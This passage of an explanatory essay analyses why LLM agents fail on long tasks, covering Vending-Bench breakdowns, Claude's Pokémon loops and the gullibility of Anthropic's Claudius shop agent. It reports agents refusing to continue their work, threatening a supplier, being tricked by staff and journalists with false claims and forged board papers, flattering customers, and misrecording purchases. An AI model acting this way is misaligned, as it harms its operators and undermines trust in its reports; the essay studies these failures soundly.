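| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but its worst run ended below the $500 it started with. Its net worth rose in only three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. Four of the nine models lost money on average. Every model, on average, stopped making sales before its runs ended, while the human was still selling at the end of the five hours.

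The comparison with the human is rough because the message limit led runs to cover different numbers of days. The human got through 67 days and o3-mini got through 222. Net worth also overstates how well an agent did if it hoarded stock. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth.

### The delivery that had not arrived

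Most of the failed runs started with the same small error. After ordering goods, the agent received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods were in the storeroom and told the sub-agent (the simulated worker who filled the machine) to put them on sale. But the goods could arrive later in the day. When the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to stock, the agent looked for an explanation other than a late delivery. It could have waited for the email confirming the delivery or checked the storeroom again the next day.

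In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent decided the system had failed. It also misremembered the rules, thinking the business would close after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and finally announced that it had closed the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the fee. Claude mistook the charge for theft and wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

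When the agent sends a message without a tool call, the program reminds it to continue its mission. Claude refused, saying that the business was dead and the case was now a matter for the police. Later it issued a notice on behalf of the universe that the business did not physically exist, and then it stopped answering. At one point it reported that $24 had been stolen and $476 was still at risk. The $476 matches its lowest net worth in the table, so the agent had lost only $24 in daily fees and could still have ordered some drinks.

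Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had even less reason to panic, because its goods had arrived and were in the storeroom throughout the dispute. It had checked the storeroom only once, before the delivery, and concluded that its supplier, Adrian Everett, had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to Everett every day with ever shorter deadlines, from 30 days down to a "1-second notice" in which it threatened "total legal destruction". By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

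Other models broke down differently after the same mistake. o3-mini wrote that it would use a tool instead of calling it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

These agents could preserve a false belief without a notes file, by repeating it in their own messages. Claude first concluded that the system had failed, then based each later conclusion on the one before. It decided that the business had to close because the system had failed, and that the fee must be a crime because the business had closed. By the time Claude wrote to the FBI, its messages were no longer about the late delivery.

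An agent can recover from this kind of error, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did by checking its belief against a date it had not written itself. It had declared its business a failure and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it began to write about itself as a character in a story. The character reread an old delivery email and noticed that its date was later than the failed attempt to fill the machine. Gemini correctly concluded that it had tried too early, had the sub-agent stock the goods and made some sales.

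### Was the memory simply full?

To test whether agents break down because their memory fills up and the program begins to drop old messages, Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, 24 days before its memory filled, so deleted messages cannot have caused its failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for about 51 days after its memory was full.

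They also calculated the correlation between the two dates across the nine models. It was 0.167, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. They concluded that growing input alone doesn't explain the failures.

The correlation is weak evidence for this because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory filled only on day 111, the correlation for the other eight is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's row may come from a single run, because its mean and lowest scores are identical for both net worth and units sold, which would be strange for five separate runs. But even 0.81 doesn't show that full memories cause failures. A model that uses few messages per day will reach every stage of a run on a later date, so the two dates would tend to move together even if memory played no part in the failures.

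The logs are better evidence. A few days after ordering goods, the agents misread the arrival date. The email with the date would normally still have been in their history, so they drew the wrong conclusion from information they had. Google's developers noticed something similar when Gemini's Pokémon team was in poor health. Gemini kept reasoning about the need to heal or escape, and for long stretches it forgot to use its pathfinder, which was still available.

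In Backlund and Petersson's comparison of memory sizes, GPT-4o mini did worse with more history. This result from one small model does not show that more memory harms agents in general, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the opposite. The agents' use of the notes tools in Backlund and Petersson's comparison differed little between memory sizes.

Five runs are too few to measure how often a model fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net worth failed to rise in two of five runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If a model broke down in one run out of ten, a set of five runs would include no breakdowns more than half the time. The experiment can therefore establish that breakdowns were common among these models and often began in the same way, but it can't rank models with similar scores. The human baseline is even more limited because it comes from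 a single run. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which is plausible but is their own estimate.

### Erasing a false belief

The logs show agents acting on false beliefs, but those agents may also be weak in other ways. Measuring the damage from a false belief requires removing it and changing nothing else. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model.

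The researchers left 13 agents on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring for 30 hours each, without giving them a task. Every hour the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, and only the agent's own files survived. They then gave each agent four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of new agents with empty memory files.

The experienced agents generally did better. On a task that required carrying objects to the highest point of the island, they averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. But when asked to build the tallest possible tower, two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any of the new ones.

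One of the weakest tower builders had wrongly concluded in its notes that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from its files and ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. Since the model and the rest of the notes were the same, the false note must have caused the difference. The test shows that a false note can make a recent model worse than having no notes at all, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose which agents to edit.

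The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, but one did overturn its own false note that the rock could not be placed. It tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and later used the rock as a step towards the highest point of the island.

Deleting a false note doesn't always remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can follow a wrong rule, store a record of what it did, and later derive the same wrong rule from the record. If Claude had deleted its blackout strategy but kept the history of its blackouts, it could have written the strategy again.

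Their remedy is to store only what happened. For each new task, the agent works out fresh guidance from its old records, uses it once and discards it. Across three models and three sets of tasks, this method had a higher success rate than an agent that stored its conclusions in all nine comparisons. Even an agent that looked up its old records without drawing lessons from them beat the one with stored conclusions in seven of the nine, and was about a point or less behind in the other two. These tasks are much shorter than a Pokémon run, and the evidence that errors return in this way is only correlational. But the method would deal with part of Claude's problem, since a record that Claude woke up at a certain Pokémon Center is true even if its conclusion about the cave is wrong.

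*KEEPER* (2026) uses the term self-consistency bias for wrong claims that survive each time an agent rewrites its memory. *Belief Memory* (2026) proposes storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability. With such a memory, Claude could have recorded that it had probably left the cave on the far side but might be back at the entrance. It would then have had a reason to check when it could not find the road.

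### How much time a false belief costs

A simple model shows why correcting errors matters as much as avoiding them. Suppose that an agent with a correct view of its situation picks up a serious false belief with probability *q* at each step, and that an agent with a false belief corrects it with probability *r* at each step. Let *s* be the share of steps that the agent spends on a false belief. Over a long run, the agent must drop false beliefs about as often as it picks them up, so (1 − *s*)*q* = *sr*, which gives

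*s* = *q* / (*q* + *r*).

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates. If the agent picks up a false belief once in 2,000 steps and takes 500 steps on average to correct it, then *q* = 1/2,000 and *r* = 1/500, and it holds a false belief during 20% of its steps. If correction takes 5,000 steps instead, the share rises to 71%, even though the agent picks up false beliefs at the same rate.

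In a run of 35,000 steps, the agent that corrects quickly would have about 14 false beliefs and the slow one only about five, so counting mistakes would make the slow agent look better. The share depends only on the ratio of *q* to *r*, so in this model halving the number of errors has the same effect on it as doubling the speed of correction.

In real agents, the rate of correction is probably not constant. A belief that Claude formed a minute ago exists in one line of reasoning, but after a day it may be in the goals, the summaries and a strategy file, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were. A critic can also raise or lower the rate. At Mt. Moon, the critic first made correction less likely by agreeing with Claude, and later more likely by detecting the loop.

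### Living by notes

Viewers have compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones and relies on written notes. A commenter under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* made the same comparison using the film *Memento*, whose main character lives this way. The comparison fits quite well because Claude knows a great deal from training, its model doesn't change while it plays, and once the program has deleted a piece of history, Claude knows only what it wrote down about it. It then can't remember how it came to write a note, so it can't recall whether the note records something it saw or something it guessed.

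People with this kind of amnesia can often still learn physical skills through practice, but during a run Claude doesn't get any quicker at walking through doors and has to reason about each one much as it did about the first.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also bad at using its notes. It wrote plenty of them but rarely seemed to read them, and viewers began guessing when it would. The commenters mention a note in which it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" that a wall had no passages, but it still tried the wall again whenever it came past.

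Opus 4.5 was much better at this. It could refer to events from roughly the last 15 minutes of play and could usually follow a route it had written down. It also noticed more often when it was repeating recent actions. In terms of the model, it corrected errors faster.

Claude Opus 4.5 still depended on its notes being right. It spent more than a week in Silph Co., an office tower, looking for a key card that was lying on the floor. It believed that what it needed was not an item on the ground, so it walked past items without picking them up. Its better memory only made it hold to this false belief more consistently. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, written about 230,000 steps into the run, found that Claude used its context better than earlier models but still needed its notes.

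Later models improved further, and Claude finished the game in 2026. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes this to steady gains in several abilities, including memory, and partly to new tools, such as one for saving a screenshot to look at later. Screenshots usefully supplement written notes because they preserve what was on the screen rather than what Claude thought about it, so Claude can look again if it misread the picture the first time.

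## Loops: repeating what does not work

On its second public attempt at Pokémon Red, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* puts an average player's time for the whole game at 26 hours. Claude went back to trainers it had already beaten, moved slowly along solid walls looking for exits, and kept taking the wrong route because it looked shorter than the right one.

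An agent is in a loop when it repeats actions that do not advance the goal, without changing its approach. Repetition can also be methodical search, in which each failure rules out an option. In Victory Road, Claude Opus 4.6 did not recognise the switch it had to cover, so it pushed a boulder onto one reachable square after another until one worked. Persistence is also different from looping, since the same approach can give a better result next time. In the Safari Zone, a park that charges for each visit and limits it to 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 17 visits to get two essential moves in its first run and five visits in its second.

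A false belief often causes a loop. But an agent that has lost state may keep trying new things instead of looping, and an agent with accurate beliefs can still loop. In the Rocket Hideout, a gang's underground base, Claude Opus 4.5 knew roughly where the elevator was but spent thousands of steps failing to reach it.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a loop only when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. A program can check for this, but the definition would miss most of the looping on the Pokémon streams. When Claude walks its character round and round a building, it presses different buttons and sees different screens, so classifying the long episodes below as loops depends on viewers' judgement that Claude was getting nowhere.

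### Why the same choice wins again

At each step, the model decides afresh based on what the program shows it. If Claude returns to a fork in a cave after the program has deleted the record of its first visit, the path that looked best before will usually look best again, even if it leads to a dead end. Claude can notice the repetition only if its recent history or notes show it.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tasks that take many tool calls. They took 300 histories, each ending just before the model chose its next action, and made two versions of each, one with the latest tool call and its result and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the history included the call and its result, and in 48.8% when it did not. The rest of the history was the same, so the omission must have caused the difference.

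However, the record is not enough to prevent loops over a whole task. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks even with its full history, and in 57.3% when the program summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summaries hardly helped. Chen and colleagues also tried a program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, but the model kept proposing them about as often as before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept repeating itself at the wall in Mt. Moon, though it had written in its notes that the wall had no passages.

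*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model might repeat something that has already failed. The paper studies models that get stuck repeating the same text while working on a problem. Suppose that in the training examples the right move comes up 70% of the time and an easy, familiar move 30%. If the model cannot tell the right move from four others, it gives each of the five 14%, and the familiar move, still at 30%, becomes its most likely choice. In general, if the familiar move has probability *p* and the model cannot distinguish *n* harder moves, each of those gets (1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as the problem gets harder.

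In a cave, the familiar move might be walking to a ladder already in the notes. A viewer once saw Claude reach a ladder it had seldom found, then turn back to check one it had seen hundreds of times. Pipis and colleagues also describe how a model grows more confident in a repetition the longer the repetition continues. But their evidence comes from small open models doing school mathematics and from an artificial graph task, so it applies to Pokémon only by analogy.

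If the same input keeps producing the same choice, some randomness should help. Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, removed most of the loops. The smaller models still wrote longer answers than the model they were trained to imitate, which suggests that they were reaching the answer through random exploration rather than working it out directly.

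*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) found a stranger version of this effect in agents that had to open a lockbox with four moving parts, where the position of one part could lock another. GPT-4o solved the lockbox in 23.3% of simulated trials when the program reported the result of each move accurately. When the program gave a false report 40% of the time, the success rate was 2.85 times as high. False reports contain no useful information about the lock, so the improvement probably came from breaking up repeated sequences of moves, which became less common at that noise level. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 30 trials per noise level.

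Looping agents fail more often, partly because hard tasks cause both loops and failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce loops by training models to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop over the action that had prolonged it. Qwen3-8B then looped in 6.1% of tasks instead of 57.3%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. An agent that stops looping still has to find an action that works, and the larger model may have been better at this.

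Newer models can detect loops, but not reliably. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) has models travel from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. In one game, Gemini 3 detected that it was going in circles and corrected its route. In another, it made the same choice at several steps and never escaped the loop.

### Where the steps went

The table lists the longest documented episodes on the Claude stream before the game's final cave. Viewers reported some lengths in hours and others in steps.

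| Place | Model | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon, second run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 hours | Claude found the way through |
| Search for the next step after missing Bill, second run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unknown; the whole run lasted 35,000 actions | The stream's operators gave up on the run |
| Mt. Moon, third run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 69 hours | The critic noticed the loop |
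| Outside Erika's gym | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 8,000 steps over 4 days | Claude left and saw the tree when it returned |
| Arrow tiles in the Rocket Hideout | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 9,000 steps | Claude took the arrow tiles |
| Silph Co. | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just over 50,000 steps | Claude picked up the key card on a chance visit |
| Mansion on Cinnabar Island | Claude Opus 4.5 | 112,000 steps | Claude came across the key |

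The stream ran at about 10,000 actions every 40 hours, so the 78 hours in Mt. Moon would have taken roughly 19,500 actions, more than half of the second run.

Opus 4.5 had used about 230,000 steps when it was working on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Silph Co. and the mansion took 162,000 of those steps, or about 70%. Some of that was ordinary exploration and fighting, so the share spent on loops was lower. Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps and finished its first visit to the Safari Zone in about 8,000. A few obstacles therefore determined how long the run took, and average steps per badge would be of little use for describing how Claude played between them.

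### What held Claude's attention

Claude repeatedly got stuck at the arrow tiles in the Hideout. These tiles push the character across the floor until something stops it. Claude knew the elevator was to its right and was too sure that it should go right, but the only route began with two arrow tiles on its left. It stood at this spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the tiles on fewer than five of them. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator. The harness may have contributed by marking arrow tiles the same way as obstacles, although viewers thought this change made the Hideout easier overall.

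Google's developers saw the same pattern on the Gemini stream. *Gemini 2.5* calls it a "topological trap", where the goal looks close but the player has to take a long detour to reach it. Gemini fell into these traps in the Rocket Hideout, a maze on Route 13 and Victory Road. Yet when it used its pathfinder to plan the whole route through the Hideout's arrow tiles, it could solve the puzzle in one attempt. It could evidently find the detour, but when it chose one move at a time, steps away from the goal kept looking like mistakes.

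Outside Erika's gym, Claude was looking for an open path, so it kept passing the tree it should have cut down. It knew the move Cut had something to do with getting in, but tried to cut through the roof.

In Silph Co., Claude ignored items on the ground, including the key card it needed. Sometimes it failed to see the card, and sometimes it mistook it for a character with nothing useful to say. Searching the whole building could not help while Claude ignored the card. Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake in Victory Road. It could see that the switch looked different from the other floor tiles, but it often called the switch an item or a decoration. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

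During the search that should have led to Bill, Claude walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. This conclusion was particularly bad because a player who thinks the game is broken has no reason to try anything new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned similarly in Vending-Bench when it blamed a late delivery on a system failure.

In the mansion, by contrast, Claude knew that it had to work the switches. Each switch opens some barriers and closes others, and Claude could not keep track of which were open and copied its mistakes into its notes. Viewers compared its eventual discovery of the key to monkeys typing Shakespeare. By the strict definition in *DeLoop*, many of those 112,000 steps would not count as loops, because pressing a switch changed the building.

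### Leaving, waiting and trying something else

Letting the whole team faint got Claude out of a loop, and Engadget was right to call it a novel solution, at least to the problem of leaving Mt. Moon. But it brought Claude no closer to Cerulean City, so Claude got stuck in a new loop of repeated defeats.

Claude was still trying to reach the city when it sacrificed its team, but to find the real exit it would first have had to give up its belief that it had already crossed the cave. A commenter under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* compared it to a hill-climber who always walks uphill and gets stuck on a small hill. This explains the sacrifice better than misalignment, which some viewers saw in it, meaning that the model was pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

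Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave, caused similar trouble in later runs. When Claude was confused, it could use Dig to escape, but leaving reset the boulder puzzles, so Claude had to solve them again from whatever notes it had. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, and some viewers think this helped it finish the game.

Opus 4.7 was also quicker to give up on an approach. This helped within a puzzle, because it tried something else sooner, but leaving a puzzle altogether could waste time. After some difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, which lights up the cave. The harness already marked the squares it could walk on, so Flash made no difference, and Claude came back to the same maze when it had only needed to keep going. Leaving did help in Silph Co., where Claude mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and worked out how to use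 the key card on a later visit. It also helped outside Erika's gym. In both places, Claude looked at the area afresh when it came back.

Claude can also repeat an attempt far longer than most people would, and Opus 4.5 got out of several places this way. Suppose it has a 2% chance of picking up the key card each time it passes. If the visits are independent, it has a 64% chance of having the card after 50 visits and a 98% chance after 200. Viewers repeatedly gave up on the run and asked the developer to step in, and Claude then found the solution by chance. But repetition helps only if each attempt has some chance of success and a failure does not undo earlier progress. If Claude holds a belief that rules out the right action, its chance of success can be very close to zero.

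Nobody knows how often the models would have escaped their loops if left running, because people ended some runs first. The operators gave up on the Bill run, and they restarted with Opus 4.6 while Opus 4.5 was still in Victory Road. On his *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page, Joel Zhang warned viewers that he might wait weeks before considering Gemini truly stuck, after which he would improve the harness and start again. David Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could spend hours on a wrong guess, whereas earlier models would have gone on more or less forever.

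A player that presses buttons at random struggles even to leave the first town, and it can make the game impossible to win by throwing away something essential. In the post on Claude's play, the author originally claimed that random presses could finish the game, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. The author still thought Claude would do better with more exploratory moves, which is plausible in a maze like Mt. Moon.

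A note can help if it includes an instruction for handling repetition. *The Brave Wanderer* is a hobbyist's account of having Claude play a Pokémon game for which it had read no guide. In the log, Claude goes in and out of one room 17 times. It later wrote itself a rule: if the same dialogue keeps coming back, the story is blocked there and it should go another way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's note about the wall recorded a failure but included no alternative to try.

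### Children get stuck too

A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* made a good objection to the claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. At the age of eight or nine, the commenter had been unable to leave the game's first room, where Claude 3 Sonnet also got stuck. The exit is a mat, and the player has to stand on it and press down. This confused enough children that the remake's designers made the mat stick out. The commenter also quoted other players' memories. One player mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall and wandered about inside. Another blacked out at Mt. Moon, thought the game was lost and deleted the saved file, and Claude also misread a blackout in almost the same place.

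Children could also ask a friend or parent or look in a guide, which Claude could not do. Another commenter, who had helped test games, pointed out that developers test them on people until players stop getting stuck. Nobody had done this for language models, so a hint that seems obvious to a child may mean nothing to Claude. The 26-hour figure is doubtful too, because it comes from people who finished the game and reported their times.

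The author replied that people get stuck but then try new things and learn from their mistakes. A commenter who had played games as a child without understanding their English text said that after about five similar defeats, he or she would suspect that something was wrong and play differently. Walking and choosing from menus had become automatic by then, so the part that kept failing stood out. Nothing becomes automatic for Claude during a run, so repeated failures do not stand out in the same way. The same difference appears in GamesRadar's report that Claude finally got out of Cerulean City after tens of hours and then walked straight back in.

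The objection shows that a single mistake, even a silly one, is weak evidence that a model lacks some basic human ability. It does much less to explain 9,000 steps beside the same two arrow tiles. The commenter who raised it later said that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been much less objectionable, and suspected that Claude's memory and vision were more to blame than its planning.

A little evidence comes from outside the comment thread. Zenkri and Brock compared OpenAI's o1 with a simple strategy based on data about how people solve lockboxes. The strategy opened the box every time, while o1 succeeded at most 80% of the time within the 20 moves allowed. But the strategy was a program, and it always received an accurate description of the lock. The PokéAgent Challenge timed human players, but only up to the first gym of another game, too short a stretch for anyone to get stuck for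 days.

No one has measured how a child plays under Claude's conditions, alone with the game for weeks with no guide, no one to ask and no option of giving up. One commenter wished for a stream of a six-year-old playing without help. That comparison would still be imperfect, because Claude has read about the game and receives its coordinates as text, while a child sees the character move and remembers the previous day's play. Total hours would reflect all these differences, so a more useful measure would be how many times a player repeats a failed action before trying something different. The only figure for people in the debate is one adult's recollection of about five repeats.

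## Gullibility: the shopkeeper that could be talked out of its goods

Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon after misreading the cave on its own. A shop agent can make the same kind of mistake, but its customers can also lie to it to get what they want. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, says that the office shopkeeper Claudius "kept getting scammed by our employees". One of Graham's colleagues got $200 out of it by claiming that it had promised a discount earlier.

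An agent is gullible when it accepts unsupported claims or requests that work against its assigned goal. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its goal was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

### Refusing dangerous orders, giving away chips

Gullibility differs from vulnerability to jailbreaking, which means talking a model past its developers' safety rules. Anthropic's employees tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused to explain how to make harmful substances and turned down orders for sensitive items, but it also gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

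In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs recalls that customers tried old jailbreaking stories on Claudius, such as a kidnapped grandmother who would die unless the model helped. He says Claudius mostly resisted them but gave free chips to someone who claimed to be very poor and to have lost their food stamps. A request for a dangerous recipe is suspicious whoever makes it, and developers train models to refuse such requests. Nothing is wrong with asking for free chips, but a shop trying to make a profit should usually say no. To recognize this, Claudius had to keep the shop's interests in mind while talking to someone friendly.

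Flattery is a separate fault from gullibility, though the two often occur together. An employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and spoke of opportunities and challenges. The compliment itself cost nothing, but Claudius kept the discount for the time being, and that lost money.

Claudius also made business mistakes that nobody had talked it into. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and it carried on after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. Claudius tended to give way to people who wanted something from it, but it did not always act on what customers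 told it, as the Coke Zero case shows.

### Discounts and metal cubes

In Latent Space's *Reality*, another interview with Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund says that when Project Vend began they expected Claudius to study which snacks sold well and try out new ones. They had not designed the shop for special orders. Petersson had hoped that Claudius would act like an entrepreneur, who might stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but it treated each request as an errand.

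One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then ordered what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the project's first phase. The losses were partly due to poor pricing, since customers did not need to deceive Claudius to get these bargains, but Claudius set the prices in a hurry to satisfy excited customers.

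Claudius's willingness to follow suggestions sometimes helped. When an employee proposed taking pre-orders for unusual goods, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so, a sensible way to avoid buying stock that nobody wants.

The discounts were harder to defend. Employees talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes over Slack, and it then let many other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. A worked example shows how quickly a discount can use up a shop's margin. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.50. A 25% discount lowers the price to $1.875, so a profit of 50 cents becomes a loss of about 13 cents. In general, if the price is *p*, the cost is *c* and the discount is *d*, the profit on a sale is

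*p*(1 − *d*) − *c*,

which is negative whenever *d* is greater than 1 − *c*/*p*. For this drink the limit is 20%. If 99 of every 100 customers are employees with the 25% discount, the shop loses $11.88 on 100 drinks. Selling more drinks only makes this worse.

After more discussion with the employee who had questioned the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again.

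Claudius also lost potential profit through inattention. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that Claudius could have bought online for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. It gave up about $85, less delivery and any handling fee, which is as much as it would lose by selling 680 of the discounted drinks in the example.

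### Onions, elections and a security guard

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a chief executive, Seymour Cash. Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at dealing with well-meaning customers but was still easy for employees to trick.

One employee, a product engineer, asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the market price was above $0.65, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was below, the employee would pay the shop. A rise to $0.90 would cost the shop 400 × $0.25 = $100, and a doubling to $1.30 would cost it $260. The shop owned no onions that would gain value and offset such a loss.

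The shop would have made money if the price had fallen, so the contract was a gamble and not a certain loss. But Seymour took the $0.65 from the middle of one supplier's price range and charged nothing for bearing the risk, although its own rules for the shop forbade margins under 50%. After another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which, as Anthropic describes it, bans contracts of this kind, Seymour apologised for its "initial overreach" and cancelled the deal. The warning was correct, but the agents appear to have accepted it as readily as they had accepted the contract.

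Claudius mishandled the vote on a name for the new chief executive. Someone proposed "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported the name, so Claudius credited it with about 164,000 votes and hailed a great moment for democracy. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that their whole part of Anthropic had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business.

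Anthropic attributes this to Claudius confusing the naming of an agent with the choice of a boss, and says that the project's overseers had to take back control. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson instead describes a deliberate trick. He remembers a man who argued to Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. In both accounts, Claudius let a customer decide who ran the shop because enough people said so.

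A third employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve it anyway.

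The largest sums appear in Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet started a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. One customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck. Another asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A third, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, said he wanted to support the business by buying 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first counted this as $1,000 of credit. Ben told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed that he should have $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so he spent no money of his own. After $13 of other purchases, he had $48,987 of credit left.

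The agent eventually estimated the cost of its Happy Hour orders at $493,345, against revenue of $40. It avoided most of these losses because, after someone questioned whether the Happy Hour was viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Ben hardly needed to lie to the agent. He described a raid on the shop as an investment in it, and the agent still listed his $1,000 as a major cash injection when it reported the crisis.

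### The newsroom test

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had grown tired of tricking Claudius, so the company gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters both the first and second versions of the shop. The newspaper published its account that December.

Claudius started with $1,000. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, a person initially had to approve its purchases, but it could later spend up to $80 on its own. It was firm at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists.

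Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to make everything in the machine free for two hours. Claudius advertised the event as an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All". PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes Long's winning argument as an appeal to Claudius's "communist roots". Another journalist then convinced Claudius that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules, and the prices stayed at zero. Claudius went on to order wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation, all of which the newsroom gave away. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* says Claudius bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes".

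Seymour Cash stopped the promotion. Long came back with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Seymour's authority and temporarily halted all for-profit sales. The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question, but in Wilkins's fuller account, Seymour resisted for a while before giving in. Claudius then made everything free for the second time.

The test ended after three weeks. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000, but Wilkins reports that the shop was about $1,000 in debt, which would mean it had lost about $2,000, including its starting money. Either loss is more than the shop's entire capital.

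*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later test with a different result. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. It refused to get firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor had Claude write a letter on fake hotel letterhead that mentioned senior Fortune staff and presented the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

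The forged letter resembles Long's board papers, but the two tests are hard to compare. Petersson's comment on the refusal was about illegal goods, which Claudius had also refused in 2025. A forged letter asking Vendo for free snacks would be a better comparison. Vendo's main problem was handling dozens of requests at once. It recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

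### An obliging friend

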